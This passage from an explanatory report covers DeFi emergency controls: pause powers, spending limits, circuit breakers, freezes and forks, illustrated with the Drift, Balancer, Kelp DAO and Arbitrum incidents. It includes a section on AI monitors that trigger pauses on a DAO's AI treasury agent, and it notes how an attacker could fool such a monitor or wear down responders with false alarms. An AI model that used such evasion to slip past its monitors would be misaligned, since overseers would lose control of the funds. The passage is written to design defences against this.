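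Gizmodo (2026) reports that Drift's team later described a six-month intelligence operation by a group connected to North Korea. According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026), the attackers persuaded council members to sign transactions that looked routine but contained hidden permission for major changes. Solana allows people to sign a transaction long before anyone submits it, so the attackers could keep the signatures until they were ready. When Drift replaced the council, the attackers obtained two valid approvals from the new one within three days.

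At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, the attackers submitted the approvals and became the exchange's administrator. They made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as collateral, raised the limits on withdrawals and borrowed real assets against it. They did not need to steal a private key, and Four Pillars, a research company, points out that the contract code worked exactly as auditors had verified.

Accounts differ on how long the theft took. TRM Labs says the attackers made 31 withdrawals in roughly 12 minutes. Hypernative, which sells monitoring and protection against such attacks, says they took only about $17.5 million in that time and most of the rest over about two and a half hours. The longer estimate is more convincing because Four Pillars found that the attackers' administrator key was still in use at 18:05, and Drift (2026) puts its pause at 18:31:47. Drift also gives a higher figure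 for the loss, $295.4 million.

If Hypernative's timeline is right, a pause in the first 15 minutes could have saved more than $260 million. Drift first warned the public around 18:10, two hours after the attackers took control, and the pause came about 20 minutes later.

The 2-of-5 threshold would have been reasonable for a council that could only pause. Two deceived members could have closed the exchange temporarily, but they couldn't have handed over the money. At Drift, however, two members could change administrators, approve collateral and raise withdrawal limits, all without delay. The table's 2.3% understates the risk because it covers only stolen keys, and these attackers just needed two members to misunderstand what they were signing.

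A 48-hour timelock would have given anyone who could cancel the change of administrator two days to notice it. Drift later promised delays for all critical administrative actions, real-time alerts, and a separate device for each signer. Signers would also have to check each transaction's content outside the program they use to sign it, which addresses the deception more directly than adding another signature would.

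The emergency measures caused further losses. The South Korean exchanges Upbit and Bithumb stopped deposits and withdrawals of DRIFT, the platform's token, so traders could no longer bring in cheaper tokens from abroad. While the price fell elsewhere, it rose on Bithumb from about 83 won to 195 won in roughly three hours, 157% above the world price. Four Pillars expects that many people who bought during the rise lost money, though the theft had not affected their accounts. Drift's users waited six months before they could claim compensation. They could at first redeem their claims for about one cent per dollar lost, according to The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026).

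### Balancer, 2025

When attackers stole tokens from Balancer on 3 November 2025, an emergency pause could have limited the loss, but the power to use it had expired on many pools. People deposit tokens in Balancer's pools so that others can trade against them. The attackers exploited a rounding error in the platform's second version across nine networks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million, while Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, put it at more than $120 million.

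Balancer designed the power to pause to expire. Its early documentation said that nobody, including its own developers, could pause the second version after three months, when the platform would become "unstoppable". *BIP-585*, a 2024 proposal, gives the usual period for Balancer's pools as six months. By then, that period had already run out for version 5 of the composable stable pool.

Thieves had robbed some of Balancer's other pools in 2023. The proposal argued for a change of policy, saying that a pause on all the affected pools could have prevented any losses. Version 6 therefore had a four-year pause window, ending in February 2028. A pause still in force then can continue for up to another 180 days, after which the pool reopens permanently. The proposal also scheduled an end to the creation of new version 5 pools, but it could not add a pause to existing ones or make depositors leave.

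This difference mattered in November 2025, when attackers emptied Balancer pools. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Hypernative's software, which Balancer had authorised to pause its pools, responded within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later every version 6 pool Balancer could pause had stopped. The attackers kept emptying version 5 pools. BlockSec says the inability to pause increased the losses and allowed copycats to join in. ForkLog reports that, according to the developers, version 5 bore most of the damage and the automatic pause saved version 6 from extensive losses.

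The comparison between the two versions is unusually close, because the same platform had the same emergency on the same day and its guardians could protect only the pools whose pause window was still open. It is not a clean experiment, since the versions held different amounts of money and the attackers chose which pools to hit first. A pause would also have saved less than the full $100 million, because some of it was taken before anyone could have reacted.

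### Should the power to pause expire?

The main argument for an expiry date is that any standing power attracts people who want to misuse it. *BIP-585* warned that outsiders might coerce Balancer's DAO or its key holders into pausing the pools and removing everyone's right to unpause them. Depositors could still withdraw, but the platform would stop working as an exchange. An expired power can't be used this way, and users don't need to trust whoever holds the keys in five years.

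Expiry dates also force a DAO to reconsider emergency powers. Each of Lido's GateSeals worked only once, lasted at most a year and could pause contracts for no more than 14 days. Lido's documentation said that a decentralised system should preferably not rely on a multisig at all, and that the inconvenience of replacing the seals was deliberate. Without such a deadline, emergency powers tend to stay in place. Elem and Talmon compare them to states of emergency in constitutional democracies, such as Israel's, which has been repeatedly renewed since 1948.

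The argument against expiry is that a contract does not become safe on a fixed date. Balancer's rule made sense if serious flaws usually appear within a few months, but version 5 dated from July 2023 and the attack came 28 months later. By then the pools' long record of apparently safe operation had given people a reason to leave money in them. AI tools that quickly find old flaws make age an even worse guide to safety.

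Balancer and Lido have both moved away from short deadlines. Balancer initially promised three months but later adopted a four-year window, and Lido replaced its expiring GateSeals with a permanent pause contract. A critic could call this the same drift towards permanent emergency powers that Elem and Talmon describe, but Lido's case is less worrying because it kept most of what expiry was meant to achieve. It limits each pause to a set period, allows one use per contract and cancels the powers of a group that stops showing it can use them.

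The invented DAO could do something similar. Its pause would have to last at least five days to cover a three-day vote and the 48-hour timelock, and longer if developers first had to write and test a repair. A limit of 14 days would give them nine days for that work, and members could vote to extend the pause if the repair took longer. If the key holders paused the treasury out of malice or by mistake, the agent would be working again within two weeks even if nobody did anything.

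## Automatic circuit breakers and spending limits

A guardian can pause a contract only after someone notices a problem, and by then the thief may have finished. On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $4.86 million from Chainflip, an exchange for trading between blockchains. The theft drained the Ethereum vault's entire liquid balance in less than ten minutes, according to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026). The attacker apparently had a valid signature from Chainflip's own key, and producing one normally takes 100 of 150 participants. A withdrawal cap in the vault's code could still have limited the loss, because code can check the amount as well as the signature.

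A circuit breaker is a rule that blocks or slows actions exceeding a set limit, without anyone having to decide at that moment.

### Caps on single transactions and lists of destinations

The simplest limit is a maximum amount per transaction. In August 2024 outsiders found a flaw in the Ronin bridge, which held more than $850 million, and withdrew the most that one transaction allowed, about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) quotes Ronin's team as saying that the limit prevented further damage. But the team took about 40 minutes to pause the bridge, and an attacker could have repeated the withdrawal many times before then. Ronin was probably also lucky that the outsiders were white hats, who report flaws instead of profiting from them.

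A per-transaction cap does not stop a thief who makes many ordinary-sized withdrawals. ICON Foundation's *ICON Network* (2026) describes an attacker who successfully replayed two genuine withdrawal messages 1,490 times in 20 minutes, each time for the original amount.

Designers can also restrict where money goes. Spark, a project whose automated software moves stablecoins among lending markets, gives every approved destination its own limit. An unlisted destination has a limit of zero, so any transfer to it fails. Spark's developers assume that an attacker might take full control of the software, so the contracts have to keep the money inside Spark's system and keep losses tolerable until a separate account can freeze everything. The same assumption suits an AI agent, because the limits then hold whether someone has hacked the agent or it has made a mistake.

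### A daily limit for the treasury agent

Suppose the invented DAO allows its agent to move $2 million a day into lending markets. This simplified version of Spark's formula, with amounts in dollars, would enforce the limit:

```solidity
uint256 left;   // allowance left after the last transfer
uint256 last;   // time of the last transfer

function spend(uint256 amount) internal {
    uint256 refilled = left + 2_000_000 * (block.timestamp - last) / 1 days;
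    uint256 allowance = refilled < 2_000_000 ? refilled : 2_000_000;
    require(amount <= allowance);
    left = allowance - amount;
    last = block.timestamp;
}
```

The allowance refills at about $83,000 an hour until it reaches $2 million. If the agent has been idle for a day and moves $1.5 million at noon on Monday, it has $500,000 left. A minute later, a request for $1 million fails. By 18:00 the allowance has grown to $1 million, so the same request succeeds. By noon on Tuesday another $1.5 million is available. If the agent uses that too, it has moved $4 million in 24 hours under a limit of $2 million a day.

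Other designs behave differently:

| Design | Most that can leave within minutes | Most that can leave in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Counter that resets at midnight | $4 million | $4 million |
| Refilling allowance | $2 million | $4 million |
| Rolling 24-hour window | $2 million | $2 million |

If a $2 million daily limit uses a counter that resets at midnight, the agent can move $2 million at 23:59 and another $2 million at 00:01. Linea's *IRateLimiter* documents a limiter with fixed periods like this for a rollup on Ethereum. A rolling window adds up all transfers from the previous 24 hours, so the contract has to keep a record of each one, which costs more in fees. A refilling allowance needs only two stored numbers. To limit transfers to $2 million in any 24 hours, a DAO can set both the maximum allowance and the daily refill to $1 million.

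The limit gives people time to respond. If the agent goes wrong with a full allowance and the guardian pauses the treasury two hours later, the agent can have moved at most $2.17 million. If nobody responds between Friday at 18:00 and Monday at 09:00, it can move up to $7.25 million. Without a limit, it could move all $50 million in one transaction.

With this limit, the agent needs about 25 days to move the whole treasury to a better market. If that market pays one percentage point more a year, the delay costs about $16,000 in interest. The limit should count only deposits into markets. If it also counted money returning to the treasury, an agent withdrawing $10 million from a failing market would have to leave most of it there for days.

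### Limits on everything leaving a protocol

In a lending market with thousands of users, a cap on each account is easy to evade, because anyone can open more accounts. ERC-7265, a standard proposed for Ethereum in 2023, measures the total outflow instead. A contract sends its outgoing tokens through a circuit breaker, which compares recent outflows with a threshold. If outflows exceed the threshold, the breaker either rejects withdrawals or holds the tokens for a cooling-off period. Meir Bank of Fluid Protocol argued in The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* that an attacker could no longer drain a contract in seconds, so most of the money could be saved.

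Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* examines one such breaker and doubts that it was worth having. The breaker measured outflows in tokens, so its threshold in dollars moved with the price. A limit of 1,000 ether allows $2 million to leave when ether costs $2,000, and $4 million at $4,000. Someone with enough capital could also trip the breaker on purpose by making a large withdrawal, which would trap everyone else's money until an administrator lifted the limit. The person who had tripped it could then withdraw at the same time as everyone else. Administrators also had no way to take stolen tokens out of the held funds and return them.

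A better implementation could fix the price problem and add a way to recover stolen tokens. Wherever strangers share a limit, it is harder to prevent someone from tripping the breaker on purpose. The hypothetical treasury avoids this problem because only the agent draws on the allowance.

Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, limits the dollar value that can leave each chain in a rolling 24-hour window. Transfers above the limit wait in a queue for up to 24 hours. Wormhole (2024) reported that several chains were often close to their limits, largely because traders were moving the same money in and out. Its developers responded by subtracting inflows from outflows for certain stablecoins. In a test on past traffic, net flows were far lower than outflows alone, so Wormhole could reduce the delays without raising its limits.

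Sovryn, a lending and trading platform, holds withdrawals for 24 hours. After an attack on 31 October 2026, its team used the hold to block seven withdrawals worth 66,134 XUSD, according to Radar Digital's *Sovryn blocks seven withdrawals after attacks on DeFi protocol* (2026). Three transactions in the same incident still took out about 604,575 XUSD, roughly nine times the amount blocked.

### Choosing the threshold

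A tight limit blocks honest users when many of them want to withdraw at once. In April 2026 hackers deposited stolen tokens at Aave as collateral and borrowed against them. Depositors feared that the collateral was worthless and withdrew about $9 billion, and the assets on the platform fell by more than a third, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Biggest DeFi Lender*. A breaker that let 5% of deposits leave each day would have trapped billions of dollars from depositors uninvolved in the theft. One argument for such a breaker is that when a market can't repay all its depositors, the first to leave get all their money and the last bear the loss, while a halt allows time to divide the loss among them. But depositors who know about the breaker also have a reason to rush to withdraw before it trips.

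A high limit doesn't stop slow losses. A thief who took $100,000 a day from the hypothetical treasury would never reach the $2 million limit and would have $36.5 million after a year.

Frequent false alarms also tempt people to switch the protection off. ICON Foundation had built an automatic shut-off but left it disabled because connection faults often set off the same type of alert. During the attack, ICON's monitoring raised an alert within seven minutes of the first replay, but staff did not start investigating for another 90 minutes, and they paused the contract at 03:53, long after the replays had ended. If the shut-off had acted on the first alert, it would have prevented about two-thirds of the replays, assuming the attacker worked at a steady pace. ICON now plans to enable it and to make its other limits trigger more easily, accepting more frequent interruptions.

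A wallet can also require approval for transactions over a limit instead of blocking them. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a wallet with a rolling 24-hour limit, above which the owner has to confirm a transaction with a second device or code. This makes a tight limit more practical, provided the owner does not start approving every request out of habit.

### Rules checked before a transaction is accepted

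An amount alone cannot distinguish a theft from a large, honest withdrawal. The Credible Layer, a system built by the company Phylax, checks what a transaction would do. Linea added it to its network in January 2026. Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* explains the procedure:

1. A project's developers write a rule, called an assertion, and register it. It takes effect after a timelock.
2. When someone submits a transaction, the sequencer, which puts Linea's transactions in order, passes it to a program that simulates it.
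3. The program compares the contracts' data before and after the simulated transaction and checks the relevant rules.
4. If the transaction breaks a rule, the sequencer drops it, and it never enters a block.

The lending platform Euler uses a rule that no single transaction may leave a healthy account open to liquidation. Developers can add such rules even to contracts whose code they can't change. In one reported case, the system prevented $44,653 in losses from a misconfigured contract that had standing permission to withdraw users' tokens.

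Elem and Talmon write that the system produces no false positives "by construction". This is true only in the sense that it blocks only what the rules forbid, and developers can write a bad rule. The sample rule in Linea's guide is meant to prevent unauthorised changes of a contract's owner, but its code rejects every change of owner, even one the current owner wants.

The rules compare the data before and after one transaction, so a theft spread over hundreds of small transactions can pass unless the contract keeps a running total. The rules protect a contract only on a network whose sequencer enforces them. Linea argues that this requires no extra trust because users already rely on the network to process their transactions, but the checking program is additional software that can fail.

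### Losses that stay within the limits

Most spending limits cap the amount an agent sends without checking what it gets in return. In January 2026 the automated system at YO, a project that invests its users' deposits, sold about $3.84 million of a permitted token and received around $122,000, according to The Defiant's *YO Suffers $3.7M Loss Due to ‘Unintended’ Stablecoin Swap*. The token had been on the approved list for a week. YO's monitoring then paused the vault, and its treasury covered the loss. YO acknowledged that its protections against bad prices were insufficient.

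A human user made a similar trade in March, swapping $50.4 million for tokens worth about $36,000 after acknowledging a warning. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) reports that Aave then announced a feature that blocks any swap that would worsen the price by more than 25%. This would stop a swap that bad, but not a long series of slightly bad ones. An agent that trades $2 million a day at prices 1% worse than the market loses $7.3 million a year.

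PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, introduced controls for AI agents on 11 November 2026. Users can cap each trade and the total traded in 24 hours, and can set the agent to stop if their portfolio falls by a chosen percentage, such as 5%. Only the user can restart it. The controls run on Coinbase's servers, where the agent cannot change them, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*. A general fall in prices could trigger the stop even if the agent had traded well.

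An agent with several accounts can exceed a limit that applies to only one of them. If it uses both Coinbase and a MetaMask wallet, neither service's controls cover what it does through the other. MetaMask's limit also leaves out some signed permissions that let another party withdraw tokens later, and it can't reliably count transactions that MetaMask can't simulate. The invented DAO can partly solve this by putting the limit on the treasury contract, so that all the agent's accounts share one allowance.

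### A limit that caused liquidations at Aave, 2026

On 10 March 2026, a safety limit helped cause about $26 million of wrongful liquidations. Aave caps the price it accepts for wstETH, a token that represents staked ether and its rewards, so that nobody can inflate the price and borrow too much. The cap starts from an exchange rate recorded on a particular date and rises from there at a set speed. A new automated program run by Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, was responsible for updating the recorded exchange rate and its date.

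The recorded rate was more than a year old and needed to rise by 6.1%, but Aave's contract allowed it to rise by at most 3% every three days. In its first update, the program set the recorded date to seven days before the update but could raise the rate only partway. According to the *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, this left the accepted price about 2.85% too low. Some adequately backed loans now appeared not to be, and liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

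Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* accepts responsibility for the update but calls the failure a narrow edge case that could arise only because the rate was so out of date. Chaos Labs staff corrected the rate by hand. LlamaRisk replies that a simulation would have caught the error before the update, and that outsiders still cannot inspect the program's code. It recommends that, before giving any program such powers, Aave ask what would happen if the program made the most extreme change its limits allow. In the hypothetical treasury, the agent might then put $2 million a day into the riskiest approved market.

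Some members suggested a second breaker that would stop liquidations after a suspicious fall in the accepted price. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported price to reject a manipulated one, so the second breaker could disable the first when Aave needed it.

### AI monitors as triggers

An AI monitor can look for suspicious patterns that a fixed limit would miss, and some developers let monitoring software pause contracts directly. Basis Desk's *Taylor Monahan Urges Crypto Circuit Breakers Over Audits* (2026) reports that Monahan, a security researcher, recommends combining AI monitoring with automatic pauses. Allen and colleagues find that techniques for detecting fraud and faulty contracts work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data, and neither condition holds when an attack is new.

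Even a low error rate can cause many interruptions. Suppose the treasury agent makes 20 transactions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, or about one every 50 days of operation. If each false alarm stops the agent for five days while members vote and wait for the timelock, the agent will be paused for about a month each year. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 100, the agent will be paused half the time.

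The DAO could limit the monitor to pausing the agent for one hour. The agent would then resume unless the guardian had extended the pause. An hour without the agent's extra percentage point costs about $57, so the DAO could tolerate many false alarms. An attacker might still set off alarms repeatedly until the key holders stopped responding, or craft transactions that the monitor classifies as normal. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also make the same mistakes. The fixed limit should therefore apply regardless of the monitor's output.

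### Who sets the limit

People choose the limits that automatic rules enforce, and someone can usually change them later. The owner of a bridge that uses Hyperlane's *rate limited ISM* can adjust the cap without replacing the contract. Holders of privileged roles can change rate limits on Linea's network, according to Linea's *Trust model*. In a published version of Spark's type of limiter on Etherscan, setting the maximum to the largest possible number removes the limit entirely. Supporters often present automatic rules as an alternative to human discretion. Linea, for example, says that its registered rules do not depend on human intervention during an attack. This is an advantage because members can debate a limit calmly and in public, and the code then applies it to everyone equally.

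Anyone who can raise a limit can defeat it. Attackers raised Drift's withdrawal limits before taking the money. People also make decisions after a limit has tripped. Sovryn's hold was automatic, but its staff chose which accounts to block. At Wormhole, 13 of the 19 operators who approve messages can release a queued transfer early, and seven can block one.

The invented DAO can narrow this discretion by making its limit easy to lower and hard to raise. The guardian could lower it immediately, since a low limit slows the agent but cannot lose the treasury's money. Raising it would take a vote and the 48-hour delay. The DAO could also restrict the size of each increase, as Curvance's *ProtocolManager* does for some settings on a lending platform. If each vote could at most double the limit, and increases had to be at least a month apart, someone who had gained control of the vote would need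 five increases over at least four months to raise it from $2 million to more than $50 million. The code enforcing these rules would have to be in a contract that nobody can upgrade.

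## Freezing funds and reversing outcomes after the fact

Nobody can cancel a harmful transaction once it is final, but people can sometimes offset it with a new change. They can freeze the address that received the money, cancel the stolen tokens and issue replacements, or change the network's software to move the balance back. A freeze may affect a single address, while a software change works only if the people who run the network's computers adopt it.

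### Freezes by token issuers

A stablecoin such as USDC is a contract that records a balance for every address. It also keeps a list of blocked addresses, and a transfer fails if the sender or the recipient is on the list. USDC's issuer, Circle, can add an address in one transaction. The holder keeps the key and the balance but can't spend the money.

After hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, Circle blocked five addresses holding about $825 million of USDC, according to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*. That is about 13% of the loss. Thieves usually hold much of their money in other assets, and no company can freeze ether, as The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) explains.

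A freeze doesn't return the tokens to the victim. The issuer can destroy the frozen tokens and create new ones for the rightful owner, but someone must first establish who owns them. In the Binance case, a court in Abu Dhabi barred Circle and other companies from unfreezing, burning or reissuing the tokens without its permission. Five days later, the US Justice Department filed its own suit over more than $1.1 billion in stolen USDC. American orders take precedence over the Abu Dhabi order if they conflict. VOA reports that the court has not yet ruled on ownership.

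People with no connection to the original events may also claim frozen money. In July 2026 a New York court let families of 9/11 victims pursue $344 million in frozen Tether, another dollar stablecoin, to collect on judgments against Iran (Patti, 2026, *9/11 Families Cleared To Pursue Iran-Linked Crypto Assets*). US sanctions authorities had linked the tokens to Iran.

Issuers also use these powers in cases other than theft. Elem and Talmon list Tether's freeze of $182 million connected with Venezuela's state oil company and the WLFI token issuer's $107 million block on the entrepreneur Justin Sun.

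### Burning and reissuing tokens

StakeWise, like Lido, gives people tokens in return for the ether they stake. When thieves took some of these tokens in the 2025 attack on Balancer, StakeWise's multisig burned the tokens the thieves held and minted the same amount for recovery. Elem and Talmon put the value at $20.7 million. The method worked because the tokens were only claims on deposits held elsewhere, and StakeWise's contracts could cancel those claims.

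The same power would let corrupt or deceived multisig signers burn an honest user's tokens. StakeWise's members later voted to give up this power. Users no longer have to trust the signers not to burn their tokens, but StakeWise could not repeat the rescue after another theft.

Companies can sometimes recover stolen money through a flaw in their own code. Thieves stole about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in February 2022 and put some of the proceeds into Oasis, a financial application. In 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a known weakness in the application's code to take the assets back. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's review of such recoveries, treats the case as a sign that courts may give orders to anyone with enough control over a contract, whatever the developers call it.

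### Networks that refuse an account's transactions

Ether and other native currencies have no issuer to freeze them, but the computers that approve a network's transactions can refuse to process those from a particular account. On networks such as Sui, these computers are called validators, and their voting power depends on how much currency they and their backers have staked. A transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so a group with just over a third can block it.

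In May 2025 a thief robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators added the thief's addresses to a blocklist in their software and stopped processing transactions from those addresses, which froze about $162 million. The validators had no control over the money the thief had already moved to Ethereum.

Blocking the thief's account needed only enough validators to refuse its transactions, and they could have undone the block by editing a list. Returning the trapped money took much broader agreement, because the network's rules still required the thief's signature to move it. Elem and Talmon record that 90.9% of the stake voted for the recovery. The validators then changed the software to move the funds without the thief's key.

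Sonic, another network hit by the Balancer attack, used a function called freezeAccount against the thief in November 2025, but the freeze failed to hold most of the funds.

Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could do so after minor changes, together about 21% of the networks. Some networks keep the list of blocked addresses in the software itself, as BNB Chain did during a $570 million theft in 2022, so every change to the list requires a new release. Others, including Sui, read the list from a settings file that operators can edit.

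### Halting a whole network

If nobody knows which accounts are involved, validators can stop producing blocks. A halt prevents everyone, including the thieves, from moving anything on the chain. BNB Chain halted during the 2022 theft, and Berachain halted in November 2025.

The operators then have to decide what to do about transactions made before the halt. The Flow network halted in December 2025 after an attacker created counterfeit tokens. Its operators first planned to roll back the network's recent history, but dropped the plan after companies that run bridges objected.

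Suppose a customer sends $1 million from one blockchain to a bridge at noon, and five minutes later the bridge pays out $1 million on Ethereum. If the first blockchain is then rolled back to its state at 11:00, the customer has the original $1 million again and keeps the payment on Ethereum. The bridge has lost $1 million, although its code worked correctly and its staff made no mistake. A rollback also erases wages, purchases and loan repayments unrelated to the attack.

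Flow instead isolated 1,060 accounts and let the others resume, an approach Elem and Talmon list as "Isolated Recovery". This spared most users, but the operators had to identify the right accounts, and anyone who had innocently received counterfeit tokens could have their account restricted too.

### The Ethereum fork of 2016

In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether. According to Travers Smith, the ether was worth $50 million to $60 million at the time and made up a third of the fund's capital. The fund's code prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to debate how to respond.

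Developers wrote new software that, at a chosen block, moved the ether without the thief's signature into a contract from which the fund's investors could withdraw it. The software changed balances only from that block on and left unrelated transactions alone. The theft therefore remains in Ethereum's record, although people often describe the change as rewriting its history.

Each person who ran a node decided whether to install the change, because no council could impose it. Some refused, and the network split into two chains with a shared history, which is called a fork. The chain that returned the money kept the name Ethereum and most of the users. The thief kept the ether on the other chain, Ethereum Classic, which still exists.

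A fork on this scale is hard to repeat now that far more businesses, loans and stablecoins depend on Ethereum. If the network split today, issuers would have to choose which chain's tokens to honour. Smaller networks still use forks. In November 2025 a board that oversees Gnosis Chain's bridge froze stolen funds, and a month later the network adopted a fork to deal with $9.4 million, according to Elem and Talmon.

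### The KelpDAO theft, April 2026

On 18 April 2026, attackers took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from a Kelp DAO bridge. rsETH represents ether that its owners have staked and then pledged again to help secure other services. Like Nomad's bridge, Kelp DAO's held the original tokens on Ethereum and was supposed to release them only after someone destroyed the same number on another network.

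The bridge received messages about events on other networks through LayerZero, a messaging service. Only one verifier had to confirm each message, and the attackers got it to confirm a false one. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that LayerZero criticised Kelp for relying on one verifier, and that Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default setting.

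Kelp paused its contracts, which protected the 40,373 rsETH still in the bridge. At the same price, these were worth about $100 million.

The attackers deposited most of the stolen tokens at Aave and other lending markets. At Aave they deposited 89,567 rsETH and borrowed 82,650 ether in token form and a small amount of staked ether, according to Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a proposal to Arbitrum's voters about the stolen money. The borrowing made recovery harder because Kelp, which issues rsETH, could act against the stolen tokens but has no power over ether. It also spread the loss to Aave's lenders and set off the $9 billion rush of withdrawals.

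Part of the borrowed money, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, ended up in an account on Arbitrum One, a rollup on Ethereum. Arbitrum has a security council of twelve members, and any nine of them can replace its core contracts without delay.

### How Arbitrum moved the ether without the key

The council used this power late on 20 April, New York time. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says 11:26 pm on 21 April, but that must be a day late, because The Block reported the freeze at 12:26 am on 21 April. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the correct date.

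Arbitrum accepts messages from Ethereum through a contract called the Inbox, and it relies on the Inbox to report who sent each message. The council's action had three parts:

1. It replaced the Inbox's code with a version containing an extra function, sendUnsignedTransactionOverride, which could name any address as the sender.
2. It used the function to send a message that appeared to come from the attackers' address and transferred the ether to a new address that nobody has a key to.
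3. It restored the Inbox's original code.

All three happened in a single Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the extra function in between. The attackers' account was left empty, although they still had their private key. Arbitrum kept running, and other users' balances did not change.

The council controlled the contract that identifies whose instructions a message to Arbitrum contains, so it could issue instructions as if it were the attackers without breaking any cryptography. In the forum discussion, Robert Greenfield pointed out that the same method could be used to impersonate any address. Other participants noted that the council had published no criteria for using it.

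The council said in its public statement that it acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity", but not that the authorities had requested or ordered the freeze. One forum participant assumed they had. LayerZero had linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, in its preliminary findings. A council member quoted by Travers Smith described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" before the decision.

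The council saved about a quarter of the value taken from Kelp, but it could not decide where the money should go because releasing it required a DAO vote.

### Competing claims to the frozen ether

On 25 April Aave Labs, Kelp, LayerZero and two other companies asked the DAO to release the frozen ether to a fund for restoring rsETH's backing. The fund's account would need signatures from three of its four signers, Aave Labs, Kelp, EtherFi and Certora. Aave Labs put the shortfall at about 76,127 rsETH, so at that week's prices the ether would have covered a little over a third of it.

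The council had moved the money in one transaction, but the DAO expected to need about 49 days to release it:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 |
| Preliminary vote | 7 |
| Wait before the binding vote | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14 |
| Timelock on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Passing the decision to Ethereum | 7 |
| Timelock on Ethereum | 3 |

Several members worried that people with open loans at Aave couldn't wait that long. Members also disagreed about who should benefit. One wanted Arbitrum's users to recover everything before anyone else received a share, since Arbitrum had saved the money. Another argued for equal treatment because the ether had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury. Aave Labs promised to cover unlimited legal costs for the council, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. The delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, complained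 that they did not get the same protection.

On 1 May a law firm served a restraining notice on the DAO for people who held unpaid court judgments against North Korea. Charlie Gerstein, in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, posted the notice where members were discussing the release of the frozen ether. His clients argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, it was North Korean property and could be used to pay the judgments. These creditors had no practical way to reach the ether while the attackers held it, but the freeze had put it under the control of people whom an American court could restrain.

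Aave LLC, an American company owned by Aave Labs, asked the court to cancel the notice. It argued in its filing, quoted in The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*, that the ether was taken from Aave's users and never belonged to the thieves. It also asked that the creditors post a bond of at least $300 million if the restraint stayed in place.

The DAO's preliminary vote passed with 90.96% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the DAO to hold a binding vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC and protected everyone who took part. But the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not spend it. yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that the order settled only the procedure,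 not whether the creditors could collect.

Aave Labs' amended *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) therefore replaced the four-party account with a wallet controlled by Aave LLC. L2BEAT's governance team, in the thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, supported the change and denied that the court had forced the DAO to make it. This is narrowly true, because the judge did not order a transfer. But the members could no longer choose the arrangement they had approved a few days earlier, and could only send the ether to Aave LLC or leave it where it was.

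On 13 May the judge postponed a further hearing and asked for more written arguments, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). Arbitrum's roundup *26 May, 2026* (2026) announced that the binding vote would close on 28 May. A vote in favour would change who held the ether during the case, but not who was entitled to it.

Most of the repair for Kelp's users came from donations and from powers over rsETH, both of which avoided the dispute about the frozen ether. A group of companies called DeFi United had raised more than 137,700 ether, worth nearly $327 million, by early May. On 6 May Aave liquidated the attackers' loans and recovered the rsETH behind them. The plan was to burn the recovered tokens on Arbitrum and return those on Ethereum to the bridge, which would cancel the excess tokens without affecting ordinary holders.

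### A second freeze on Arbitrum

Arbitrum's council used the same power after the Binance theft. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October 2026, it moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, out of the attackers' reach. Binance asked for the assets on 5 November. According to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), its proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour by 2 December, more than the 150 million needed for the result to count. Voting was due to close two days later, and at least 18 more days had to pass before any transfer.

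Binance's proposal included terms for rival claims from the start. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the proposal forbids delivery of the assets while a court order blocks it. Binance must also keep the assets separate during any lawsuit and surrender them, or their value, if a court decides they belong to someone else. The Abu Dhabi court had named the Arbitrum Foundation among the holders of frozen assets, so the DAO's approval was again only one of the permissions Binance needed.

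### What a recovery requires

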